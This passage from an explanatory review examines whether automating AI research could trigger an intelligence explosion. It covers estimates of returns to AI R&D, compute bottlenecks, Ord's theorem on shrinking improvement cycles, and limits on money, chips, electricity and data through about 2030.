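Tadepalli doubts the standard model's implication that a large enough number of weak researchers can always replace a strong one. It seems implausible that, as the model implies, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do, which he calls capability, from the amount of work it does per unit of computing, which he calls efficiency. If only efficiency improves, AI needs almost no computing for its tasks, but progress has to wait for people to finish the rest. If only capability improves, a fixed number of chips has to cover more tasks, so each task gets less computing. A self-sustaining acceleration requires both to improve fast enough, and the slower one limits the rate of progress.

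He estimates capability from METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that AI completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. Using the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that people still have to do. This gives capability returns of 3.45, which is above 1, but the range runs from 0.60 to 8.22.

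His efficiency returns are the 1.07 in the table. AI became about 2.5 times as efficient each year while research staff grew 2.4-fold, so efficiency grew only slightly faster than staff. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. His more reliable result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations.

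That result weakens arguments based on how impressive new models are, because AI might learn to do nearly every research task and still be too expensive to run to set off an explosion. But the capability estimate assumes that software engineering tests represent AI research, and that long tasks differ from short ones only in length. If judgement about which experiments to run is a separate skill, capability could be a bigger obstacle than cost.

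### How useful a smarter model has to be

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* examines how much one step in AI capability would have to speed up research before progress could accelerate without more people or chips. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 are one point apart on this index.

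The calculation multiplies three numbers. The first, returns to research, is about 1, on the assumption that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year. The second is the effect of efficiency on the index, which rises by about 0.065 points for each 1% gain in efficiency. The third, the effect of an extra point on research, is almost unknown. For the product to exceed the threshold, each extra point has to make research at least 15% more productive.

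For a rough comparison, the paper uses Anthropic engineers' own estimate that Claude made them four times as productive. Over the 16 points that separate Opus 4.8 from a model released in February 2025, that is a gain of about 9% per point. The fourfold estimate is probably too high, so the true gain may be even lower.

This is a reasonable sign that the loop was too weak in early 2026, but the threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. The paper also cites a much faster rate of algorithmic progress, tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort were still tripling, returns would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so the same 9% would exceed it. But AI companies have recently put far more computing into AI coding, so research effort may be more than tripling, which would raise the threshold again.

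Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the authors, call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026). They see several reasons why an acceleration might not last but no overwhelming evidence for any of them, and they can't rule out a long and rapid one. They expect the effect of each point to keep rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

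Returns could also change during an acceleration. If AI is good at improving only some of the processes that training depends on, the others will eventually make up most of the cost and the acceleration will end. Some processes are also near a natural limit. For example, a program that already uses chips at 50% of their capacity can improve only twofold.

### When experiments need chips as well as researchers

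AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests take computing power. About 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If a company had a million times as many researchers but no extra chips, most of the researchers might be waiting to run their experiments.

How much this matters depends on how easily labour can replace chips in research. Economists measure that with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is 0, research needs labour and chips in fixed proportions, and extra labour alone achieves nothing. The higher σ is, the more easily researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, for instance by planning fewer and better experiments. The table shows how much research output would rise if labour grew but the supply of chips didn't, assuming that labour and chips matter equally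 at the start.

| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 |

If σ is below 1, adding labour cannot raise output above a fixed ceiling. The value of σ matters a lot because AI labour could grow so much. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that total AI thinking is growing more than 500 times as fast as total human thinking.

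Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ from data on AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their main model, labour and chips were good substitutes, so a shortage of chips would not stop an explosion. In their alternative model, useful experiments have to keep pace with the size of the largest AI systems. There, σ was about 0, which would mean that AI labour is nearly useless without more chips. They had limited data on computing and wages, so they can't tell from their results which model is right.

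The disagreement is about whether researchers can learn from small experiments. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for an experiment of a given kind, so researchers can run more of them on the same chips. If small tests predict what will happen in large models, researchers can run more useful experiments as efficiency improves, and compute limits them less and less. If only tests near full size are informative, experiments have to grow with each new generation of models, which uses up the compute saved.

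Even a moderate bottleneck raises the returns needed for growth to accelerate. With σ equal to 1 and equal weights, AI labour has only half its former effect on research, so if experiments got no cheaper, returns would have to exceed 2 instead of 1. Of the estimates above for AI and related software, only the one for logic puzzles is that high. But *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* lists ways around the bottleneck, such as better predictions from small experiments and improvements that need no experiments at all. Automated researchers would have a strong reason to look for these, whereas human researchers with plentiful chips have had less reason to.

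Chips may also limit how much good algorithms can achieve. The transformer improves large training runs much more than small ones. In research that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites, Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimate that pre-training methods improve about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If the best new ideas help only in bigger models, a company with a fixed number of chips would eventually have too little computing power to benefit from them.

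This is the strongest reason to doubt that software alone could produce an explosion, but it is a weaker objection to an explosion that also includes chips and money. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models links between research in different sectors and lets higher output pay for more research. In its simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't change that result if automation advances fast enough. Forethought estimates about a 50% chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself. It gives higher odds for loops that include better chips or more chip factories, but those loops depend on how long the chip supply can keep growing.

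### Whether a million AI researchers can work at once

The growth equation treats λ as a constant, so each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there are already. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because someone has to find an improvement, install it and test it before work on the next one can begin.

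One proposal is that only so many people or AI systems can usefully work on research at once, and that better tools for dividing and combining work raise this limit. If the limit rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual conclusions hold. If it rises somewhat more slowly, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises slowly enough, automation makes growth faster but doesn't make it accelerate.

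AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people because copies can start with identical knowledge and share results instantly. But identical copies also tend to have the same ideas, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects the number of useful researchers to rise sharply when AI takes over research, then reach a limit that nobody has measured. He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than this limit has, so past rates of progress are little help in estimating the limit.

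### What data would decide it

The most valuable number in Tadepalli's simulations is how fast AI gets cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance. His range for this efficiency growth is about 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth of efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Outsiders have to infer this rate from the prices of publicly available models, but AI companies could measure it directly on their own best systems, after removing the effect of better chips.

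Companies could also publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. There is no public data on the last. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suggest that governments collect figures on computing use and capital spending confidentially, since companies may not want competitors to see them.

To measure the compute bottleneck, a company could randomly give some teams more researchers and others more chips, then compare their progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests the cheaper option of asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both. If doubling either alone would achieve little but doubling both would achieve a lot, the bottleneck is severe. Managers' guesses would be less reliable than an experiment, but better than the present lack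 of data.

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed period to work on one well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently. Researchers could find the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, then improve the agents' tools for working together and see how far that limit moves. A small training problem can't show whether experiments on the largest models are necessary, so a good result would still leave open whether compute is a bottleneck.

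## How short a cycle of improvement can become

In the growth equation for AI research, every small improvement in AI speeds up research immediately. In practice, a company has to design, train, test and deploy a new model before that model can help build the next one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), Toby Ord found that progress can still accelerate enormously despite this delay, but that its curve becomes vertical only if the delay shrinks towards zero.

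### Improvement in steps

Ord calls the length of one full cycle the "generation time", a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. He gives the example of feedback from a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to get back to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps a tenth of a second long. These steps are short enough that a smooth curve describes the noise well enough. In AI the steps may last months or years, and a smooth curve can then be badly wrong.

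*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also describes self-improvement as a series of numbered versions, each made by changing the one before. It adds that a more capable version isn't automatically better at producing further improvements. A company could therefore go through many cycles that make AI more useful without making the next cycle faster or more productive.

### Why steps of equal length never reach infinity

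Let *A*ₙ be the capability of AI after *n* cycles, and let *f*(*A*ₙ) be the amount that the next cycle adds. Then

$$A_{n+1} = A_n + f(A_n)$$

Suppose that each cycle takes six months and adds the square of the current capability. Starting from 1, capability rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 in two and a half years. But it never becomes infinite, because only a limited number of cycles fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. If capability instead grows continuously, following *dA*/*dt* = *A*² with six months as the unit of time, it reaches infinity after six months, because every tiny gain immediately helps to produce the next.

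In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) found the same thing when they added a delay to the standard growth equation. The amount of AI labour then depends on how capable AI was a fixed time earlier, because companies need time to deploy each improvement. Without the delay, their example reaches infinity in about 17 months, but any fixed delay, however short, prevents that.

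With a three-month feedback delay, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, an AI that had already improved a thousandfold would reach a millionfold improvement about 6.4 months later, and a trillionfold about 6.4 months after that. Li and colleagues offer these numbers as illustrations, not forecasts. Their proof doesn't cover a system that also has an instantaneous route for feedback. No real route is instantaneous, but a very fast one could make the longer delay matter much less.

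### The theorem

Cycles don't have to stay the same length. Let *T*ₙ be the generation time of the *n*th cycle and Δ*A*ₙ the capability it adds. Ord proves that capability reaches infinity in a finite time if, and only if,

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n < \infty \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n = \infty$$

In words, the lengths of the cycles must add up to a finite total, and the gains must add up without limit.

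If the lengths of the cycles add up without limit, only finitely many cycles finish before any given date, and their finite gains add up to a finite total. If the gains from all the cycles have a finite total, capability can't rise by more than that total, however many cycles there are. If the lengths have a finite total and the gains don't, infinitely many cycles finish by a finite date, and together they take capability past every finite level.

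Success on one condition can't make up for failure on the other. Ord gives two extreme examples:

- The cycles take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on, and each multiplies capability by 2 to the power of its current value. These lengths add up without limit, though very slowly, so the curve never becomes vertical.
- The length of the *n*th cycle is 1/*n*^1.01 years, which shrinks very slightly faster, and the gains are only 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. These lengths have a finite total, so the curve does become vertical.

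The theorem classifies curves by whether they eventually become vertical, but the date of superintelligence depends on what happens much earlier. In the example that never becomes vertical, capability grows from 1 to a number with more than 600 digits in four cycles, or about two years. In the other example, capability rises slowly and reaches infinity only after about 101 years.

In Solomonoff's scenario, AI researchers speed up their own computers, and capability reaches infinity in a finite time because each cycle takes half as long as the last. Shrinking doubling times alone aren't enough for this. In the example with six-month cycles, capability doubles faster and faster because each cycle adds more, but it never reaches infinity because the cycles don't get shorter.

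### Growth that accelerates but never becomes vertical

Even smooth equations allow growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity at a finite date, though only within a narrow range. The table shows some of the cases Ord gives. In it, *t** is the date at which the formula reaches infinity.

| Rate of improvement | Capability over time grows roughly as | Becomes vertical? |
|---|---|---|
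| √*A* | *t*² | No |
| *A* | *e*^*t* | No |
| *A* log *A* | *e*^(*e*^*t*) | No |
| *A* (log *A*)² | *e*^(1/(*t** − *t*)) | Yes |
| *A*² | 1/(*t** − *t*) | Yes |

In the third row, the number of doublings itself grows exponentially. That could happen if there were *A* AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as *A* grew, because they could learn from one another's work. But slightly stronger feedback would make the curve vertical, and duplicated work or harder problems could easily make the growth slower than exponential.

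If improvement comes in steps, a much wider range of growth patterns can avoid becoming vertical. Growth is faster than exponential whenever each cycle adds proportionally more than the last, but it can't become vertical unless the cycles shrink towards zero length. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that they can, so he treats accelerating growth without a vertical line as the default form of an intelligence explosion. For example, if AI improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, capability would grow roughly as *e*^(0.05*t*²), with *t* in months. This is finite at every date, though many people would conclude from the first three months that capability was heading for infinity.

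This claim is about the shape of an explosion, not whether one will happen. In a July 2026 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably wouldn't cause an intelligence explosion, but that judgement doesn't follow from the theorem.

### An example with a shortest cycle

If the first cycle takes six months and each later one is 10% shorter than the last, the cycles take 6, 5.4, 4.86 months and so on, which adds up to 6/0.1 = 60 months. Infinitely many cycles would therefore fit into five years if nothing stopped them from shrinking.

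Now suppose that no cycle can take less than a month. Cycle length reaches this floor after 17 cycles, or about 50 months, and every later cycle takes a month. If each cycle multiplies capability by the same factor, progress from then on is six times as fast as at the start. The table shows other possible floors.

| Shortest possible cycle | Cycles before the floor | Months before the floor | Pace multiplier at the floor |
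|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7 | 31 | 2 |
| 1 month | 17 | 50 | 6 |
| 1 week | 31 | 58 | 26 |
| 1 day | 50 | 60 | about 180 |
| None | no floor | no floor | no limit |

For the first two and a half years, the floor makes no difference in any of these cases. Someone watching the cycles get shorter during that time couldn't tell whether progress would end up twice as fast or 180 times as fast.

### Where superintelligence would fall

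Ord expects an explosion to go through several phases if each cycle improves AI by a similar proportion:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at human speed.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the cycles get shorter, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The cycles reach their shortest length, and growth becomes exponential again, but at machine speed.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

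That ceiling might be far below the limits of intelligence itself. For example, today's chips or neural networks may have lower limits, or the training data may lack information that people never wrote down. If the ceiling is too low for superintelligence, rapid progress would end without reaching it, and there would be no time between the two to measure.

Otherwise, the gap depends on the phase in which superintelligence arrives. In the example with a floor of one month, suppose the Singularity starts once progress is at least three times as fast as at the start, which happens after 11 cycles, in month 41. If AI needs six cycles to become superintelligent, it gets there in month 28 and the gap is minus 13 months. With 14 cycles, it gets there in month 46, while the cycles are still getting shorter, and the gap is five months. With 30 cycles, it gets there in month 63, well into the machine-speed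 phase, and the gap is 22 months.

Without a floor on cycle length, all the cycles after month 41 would fit into the next 19 months, so the gap could never be longer than that, however many cycles superintelligence took. With a floor of one month, each additional cycle adds a month, so the gap could be long even though progress is very fast throughout. But if the Singularity required progress to be ten times as fast, that floor would prevent it from ever starting in this example.

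### What sets the shortest cycle

The cycles that improve AI vary greatly in length. Ord estimates that developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, while designing better pre-training takes months. An AI might revise its scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. But an AI that kept rewriting the scaffolding around an unchanged model would probably soon run out of useful changes, so cycles of a few seconds probably couldn't sustain progress for long. Liu and colleagues also report that models that can't reliably identify their errors can fail to correct their answers or make them worse.

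Training runs are a more serious constraint. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calls them the most significant slow process in AI research and says they can take three months or more. In the paper's main calculation, which leaves out training time, AI software first doubles in efficiency in 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the last, so the ninth takes about two weeks. At that pace, six doublings would occur during a three-month training run, so each new model would have to be about 64 times as efficient as the one before, unless much of the improvement came without a new run.

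Epoch AI found that training times for the largest language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects this trend to stop around 2027, when runs reach about nine months. A company that starts a very long run commits itself to the chips and methods it has on the first day, and a rival that waits for better ones can overtake it with a shorter run. If algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, runs of more than 8.6 months aren't worthwhile.

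The same reasoning suggests that faster progress would make training runs shorter. If algorithms improved threefold every five weeks instead of every year, the longest worthwhile run would be about a month. The recent trend toward longer runs is therefore weak evidence about what companies would do during an intelligence explosion.

Companies could also use better algorithms to shorten training. Tom Davidson's rough research note for Forethought, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), points out that when training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train an equally good model in half the time instead of a better model in the same time. Davidson estimates that, without retraining, software has to double in efficiency about five times before progress becomes twice as fast. With retraining it takes about six doublings, because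 one goes into shortening the training run, so progress takes only about 20% longer to double in speed.

Retraining delays progress more if AI takes over research suddenly, before companies have shortened their training runs. In one version of Davidson's simple model, the formula reaches infinity in five months without retraining. With retraining, it takes 16 months if the initial training run lasts 100 days, and ten months if it lasts 30 days.

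Ord and Davidson disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Davidson's calculation assumes that companies can keep making training faster by dividing the work among enough chips, and he accepts that retraining would slow progress much more if they couldn't. Ord expects this to stop working eventually. Davidson's curve would be a good guide to almost everything of practical interest if cycles can shrink to a day, but it would soon be far too steep if they can't get shorter than a month. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could also avoid some retraining by repeatedly improving a finished model, but nobody knows how much a model can be improved this way.

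Experiments have a minimum length too. Trammell explains that an experiment is partly a chain of computations, each needing the result of the one before. More chips let researchers run more experiments side by side, but only better technology, such as faster chips, can reduce the time the chain takes. Researchers can't avoid the wait by trying every possible model at once. If each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, there would still be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, too many even to store.

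Cycles that include chip production are the slowest, because better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. They may get longer as companies grow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the time a company needs to prepare for it. If superintelligence requires several new generations of chips, very fast software cycles would shorten only part of the wait.

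### The lack of a scale for intelligence

The theorem requires a number for capability, but researchers don't agree on what that number should measure. AI researchers usually test many separate skills, but one of them, François Chollet, argues that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently, so a system that needs less data to learn the same thing is more intelligent. Even people who agree on which of two systems is more intelligent might disagree about how much more.

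The choice of scale partly determines whether AI progress looks faster than exponential, as it does with chess ratings. It has much less effect on whether progress becomes vertical, because if a quantity reaches infinity on a certain date, its logarithm reaches infinity on the same date.

Some scales can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Ord's example is the average time a system runs before it makes a mistake. That time becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes, but the same progress, measured as the percentage of correct answers, ends at 100%. METR's time horizon is a somewhat similar measure. An infinite horizon would mean that AI was completely reliable at the kinds of computer tasks in the test, but it might still be poor at learning on the job or having new ideas. A vertical line on a graph of time horizons would therefore not show that superintelligence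 had arrived.

The theorem also does not identify the level at which AI becomes superintelligent, so the six, 14 and 30 cycles in the example are invented. Ord warns that nobody can confirm or rule out a vertical curve from a limited period of measurements, because faster growth later can make up for slow growth now.

Generation time is easier to measure than intelligence. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and for the later stage in which models practise on problems with checkable answers. A few years of reports would show whether cycles were getting shorter and whether they were approaching a minimum length.

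## How long money, chips and electricity can keep growing

AI can improve quickly for years without improving itself, as long as companies keep putting more money, chips and electricity into it. So far they have paid for larger training runs mostly with advertising profits, investors' money and loans, none of which can multiply every year for long. If superintelligence arrives while these inputs are still growing quickly, it might find ways to keep progress going. Otherwise the pace of progress depends on how fast the inputs can grow, and growth in several of them looks likely to slow around 2030.

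### Current growth rates

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, has grown about fivefold a year for the leading language models since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Companies use more chips, run them for longer and buy better ones, and the effects multiply. The cost of a training run has grown more slowly, because each dollar buys about 1.49 times as much computing as it did a year earlier. Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives 3.4, close to the 3.5-fold annual growth in cost that Epoch AI measures.

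| Input | Growth per year | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the leading models | 5× | Money, power, length of runs |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold | 2.5× | Memory, chip packaging, factories |
| Computing power per dollar | 1.49× | Limits of chip design |
| Efficiency of algorithms | about 3×, very uncertain | Ideas that get harder to find |
| Research staff at leading companies | about 2.4× | Supply of skilled people |
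| Electricity for data centres (projected to 2030) | about 1.15× | Grid connections, turbines, transformers |

Algorithms are the hardest input to measure. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year, but cheaper chips and competition between companies also lower prices. A forum post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, suggests a far higher rate for reductions in the computing needed to match an older model. That rate probably overstates how fast the best models gain from new algorithms, because developers who are catching up can copy methods that others have already tested.

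Training compute can't grow fivefold a year indefinitely while the supply of new computing power grows only 2.5-fold. The leading companies have sustained the faster growth partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15–20% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. If they had 20% and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world total tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. From then on they could grow only as fast as the whole industry.

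Longer training runs can't make up the difference either. Epoch AI expects runs to stop getting longer around 2027. If nothing replaced the 1.4-fold yearly increase in length, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold.

### Company cash and AI's own earnings

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, 2026). The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, so it is a poor guide to AI spending in any single year. But the boom has already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash than their businesses bring in.

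In its May newsletter, Epoch AI expected worldwide investment in AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. The International Energy Agency's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) reports that five technology companies now invest more than the whole world invests in oil and gas production.

Even optimistic spending forecasts imply slower growth in computing power than the leading companies are used to. EconoTimes' *AI Demand Could Lift Data Center Spending to $2.1 Trillion by 2028* (2026) reports a Bank of America forecast that data centre spending will rise about 45% a year, from $1 trillion in 2026 to $2.1 trillion in 2028. If chips keep improving at their recent rate, the amount of computing power that companies buy would slightly more than double each year.

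AI revenue is the main reason to expect more than that. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. Its spending on computing reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined Anthropic's expansion and concluded that a lack of finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

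It could still become one within a few years. Once the leading companies have taken most of the available chips, fourfold growth in their computing would require the world's AI investment to more than double every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, that investment would pass $8 trillion in 2030, or about 7% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth, and Furman's figures for the American economy show no such acceleration so far.

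### When one training run would cost 1% of world output

A simple calculation can estimate roughly how long the current trend can last. Suppose the largest training run in late 2026 costs $1 billion. (Longterm Wiki lists a projection that the largest runs will pass that cost by 2027.) Suppose also that computing per dollar keeps improving 1.49-fold a year and that world output stays at about $120 trillion. The cost of a run would then have to rise 1,200-fold to reach 1% of world output, or $1.2 trillion.

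| Growth in training compute per year | Growth in cost per year | Years until a run costs 1% of world output | Increase in training compute by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 3.4× | 5.9 | 12,000-fold |
| 4× | 2.7× | 7.2 | 21,000-fold |
| 2.5× | 1.7× | 13.7 | 280,000-fold |

At the current growth rate, the largest training run would cost 1% of world output in late 2032. That date doesn't depend much on the starting cost. If the largest run already costs $5 billion, the date is only about 16 months earlier. Slower growth would delay it by years, but the run that reached 1% would produce a larger model because chips would be much better by then.

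Money would probably become a problem before 2032, because a company needs access to all the chips for a training run at once. If a run takes six months and the chips last four years, buying them costs about eight times as much as the run itself. Once a run cost $150 billion, buying the chips would cost 1% of world output. At the current growth rate, runs would reach that cost in about four years. The company could use the chips for other work afterwards, but someone would have to pay for them up front.

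### Memory, packaging and power

AI chips need large amounts of fast memory, which specialised factories join to processors in a process called advanced packaging. The International Energy Agency (IEA) lists memory and packaging among the bottlenecks for new data centres, along with gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines. It plots the delays on a scale that runs to six years. Epoch AI estimates that a company can build a gigawatt data centre in about two years, so construction may not be the slowest part.

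Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in computing adds about a year of preparation, which would slow growth considerably. At fivefold annual growth, computing increases tenfold every 17 months. If companies start a project ten times larger every 17 months, but each takes a year longer to prepare than the last, they finish 29 months apart. Computing then grows about 2.6-fold a year, even if the companies never run short of money.

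Electricity grows more slowly still. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity demand, up from 485 in 2025. The agency's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 raised the 2030 figure to about 1,000, as Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*. Within that total, electricity use by AI data centres grows faster, tripling over the five years.

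Tripling the electricity would more than triple the computing, because newer chips do more with each watt. OpenAI's power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing grew about fourfold a year, so its computing per watt rose by about a third annually. If that continued across the industry, the electricity the IEA projects for 2030 would support about 13 times as much AI computing as in 2025. Growth of 2.5-fold a year would increase computing nearly 100-fold over the same period. Either the IEA's projection is too low, chip efficiency will improve much faster, or the growth of computing will slow well before 2030.

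The projection could be too low, because developers want to build much more. Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026) reports from the *World Energy Outlook* that fewer than 100 large AI projects would together need 50 gigawatts, roughly Britain's peak demand. Running all year, they would use about 440 terawatt-hours, most of the increase the agency projects for all data centres. In some of the main growth markets, planned projects would need more power than their entire current peak demand. The agency says bottlenecks make the more aggressive near-term scenarios less likely, though investment to remove the bottlenecks could allow faster growth later.

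Some American developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating power on site. The IEA expects on-site gas plants to supply data centres with 15 to 27 gigawatts worldwide by 2030, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. But these plants need turbines, and orders of turbines for data centres rose 70% in 2025, so developers may have to wait for turbines instead.

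### Training data and researchers

Longterm Wiki summarises an Epoch AI estimate that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of high-quality text, and that developers will use it up between 2026 and 2032. Under the usual rule for efficient training, the model and its training text grow in proportion, so increasing compute fivefold each year requires about 2.2 times as much text each year. At that rate, a developer that uses 40 trillion tokens today would reach 300 trillion in about two and a half years.

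A shortage of text would probably not stop progress in 2029. Developers can train models on the same text several times, on artificially generated text, or on problems with checkable answers. These substitutes work best where a computer can check the results, so the shortage might slow AI in fields like management and medicine more than in mathematics. That would delay superintelligence in particular, because Bostrom's definition requires excellence in practically every field.

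The number of human researchers can't keep growing rapidly for long either. A company with 2,000 research staff that grew 2.4-fold a year would need about 160,000 after five years. There aren't that many people with the right skills, and later recruits would probably contribute less than the first. For research effort to keep growing at this rate into the 2030s, AI will have to do most of the additional work.

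### Epoch AI's forecasts for 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, published in August 2024, examined power, chip manufacturing, data and latency (delays as information moves through a very large system) together. Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ calculations would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 400 times as large as the largest run Epoch AI lists, Grok 4, which was released in July 2025 and took about 5 × 10²⁶. The present trend of fivefold annual growth could continue until spring 2029, a little over two years from late 2026, before runs reached the size in the 2024 forecast.

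Epoch AI's September 2025 report *AI in 2030* again found that exponential growth in computing, investment, data, hardware and energy would probably continue until 2030. The most likely reasons for a change were a loss of investor confidence, strict regulation, shortages of chips or power, and AI that automates much of its own research. The last could make growth faster. Google DeepMind commissioned the report, according to Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, but the conclusions are Epoch AI's own.

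The May 2026 newsletter is more pessimistic, and argues that the growth of computing at the leading companies is "not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon". Epoch AI's November dashboard still projects that the trends will continue through 2030. Both can be right if the leading companies spend the next few years taking up the rest of the world's chips. That would keep their growth going until about the end of the decade, but leave no easy source of growth after it.

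### Superintelligence soon or much later

If growth slows around 2030, small differences in how much more progress superintelligence requires would greatly change when it arrives. A forum comment, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, predicts that training systems will reach five gigawatts between 2029 and 2031, at a cost of at least $50 billion a year. After that, it predicts that pre-training compute will grow little faster than the amount of compute a dollar buys.

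At 1.49-fold a year, training compute would take four years to grow as much as it now does in one. The table assumes that the present pace lasts until the end of 2030 and that training compute then grows only as fast as chips improve. The right-hand column also assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient every year, before and after the slowdown.

| Progress still needed (in years at the present pace) | Superintelligence if only computing matters | Superintelligence if algorithms also improve |
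|---|---|---|
| 3 | end of 2029 | end of 2029 |
| 5 | early 2035 | late 2032 |
| 8 | early 2047 | early 2038 |

If progress slows, someone who thinks superintelligence needs three more years of work at the present pace and someone who thinks it needs eight could predict arrival dates 17 years apart. A forecaster might therefore reasonably give superintelligence a good chance of arriving by 2030 and a much lower chance in each year of the following decade.

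If algorithms keep improving, they remove much of the difference, as the right-hand column shows. They might not keep improving, because researchers need chips to test ideas and some of the best ideas help only in larger models. Recent efficiency gains have been large, though. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

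The slowdown would also be more gradual than assumed in the table. If purchases of computing power had been growing 2.5-fold a year and spending on chips then stopped rising, companies would still add new and better chips to the ones they already own. If no chips wore out, their total computing power would grow 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third. Epoch AI likewise sees no reason to expect progress to hit a "wall" in 2029.

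The more ambitious reply is that revenue from AI will fund its growth. If AI could do a large share of the world's office work, companies might earn enough to keep multiplying their investment well past 2030. That seems plausible, but AI would have to become useful across the economy before the cheap growth runs out. The extra revenue also wouldn't get memory factories and transmission lines built any sooner unless AI sped up construction too.

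If neither reply holds and superintelligence needs much more progress, AI would advance fastest in the late 2020s and then slow down without having reached superintelligence. People might look back on those years as a Singularity that ended early, or as More's Surge.

### Physical limits on computing

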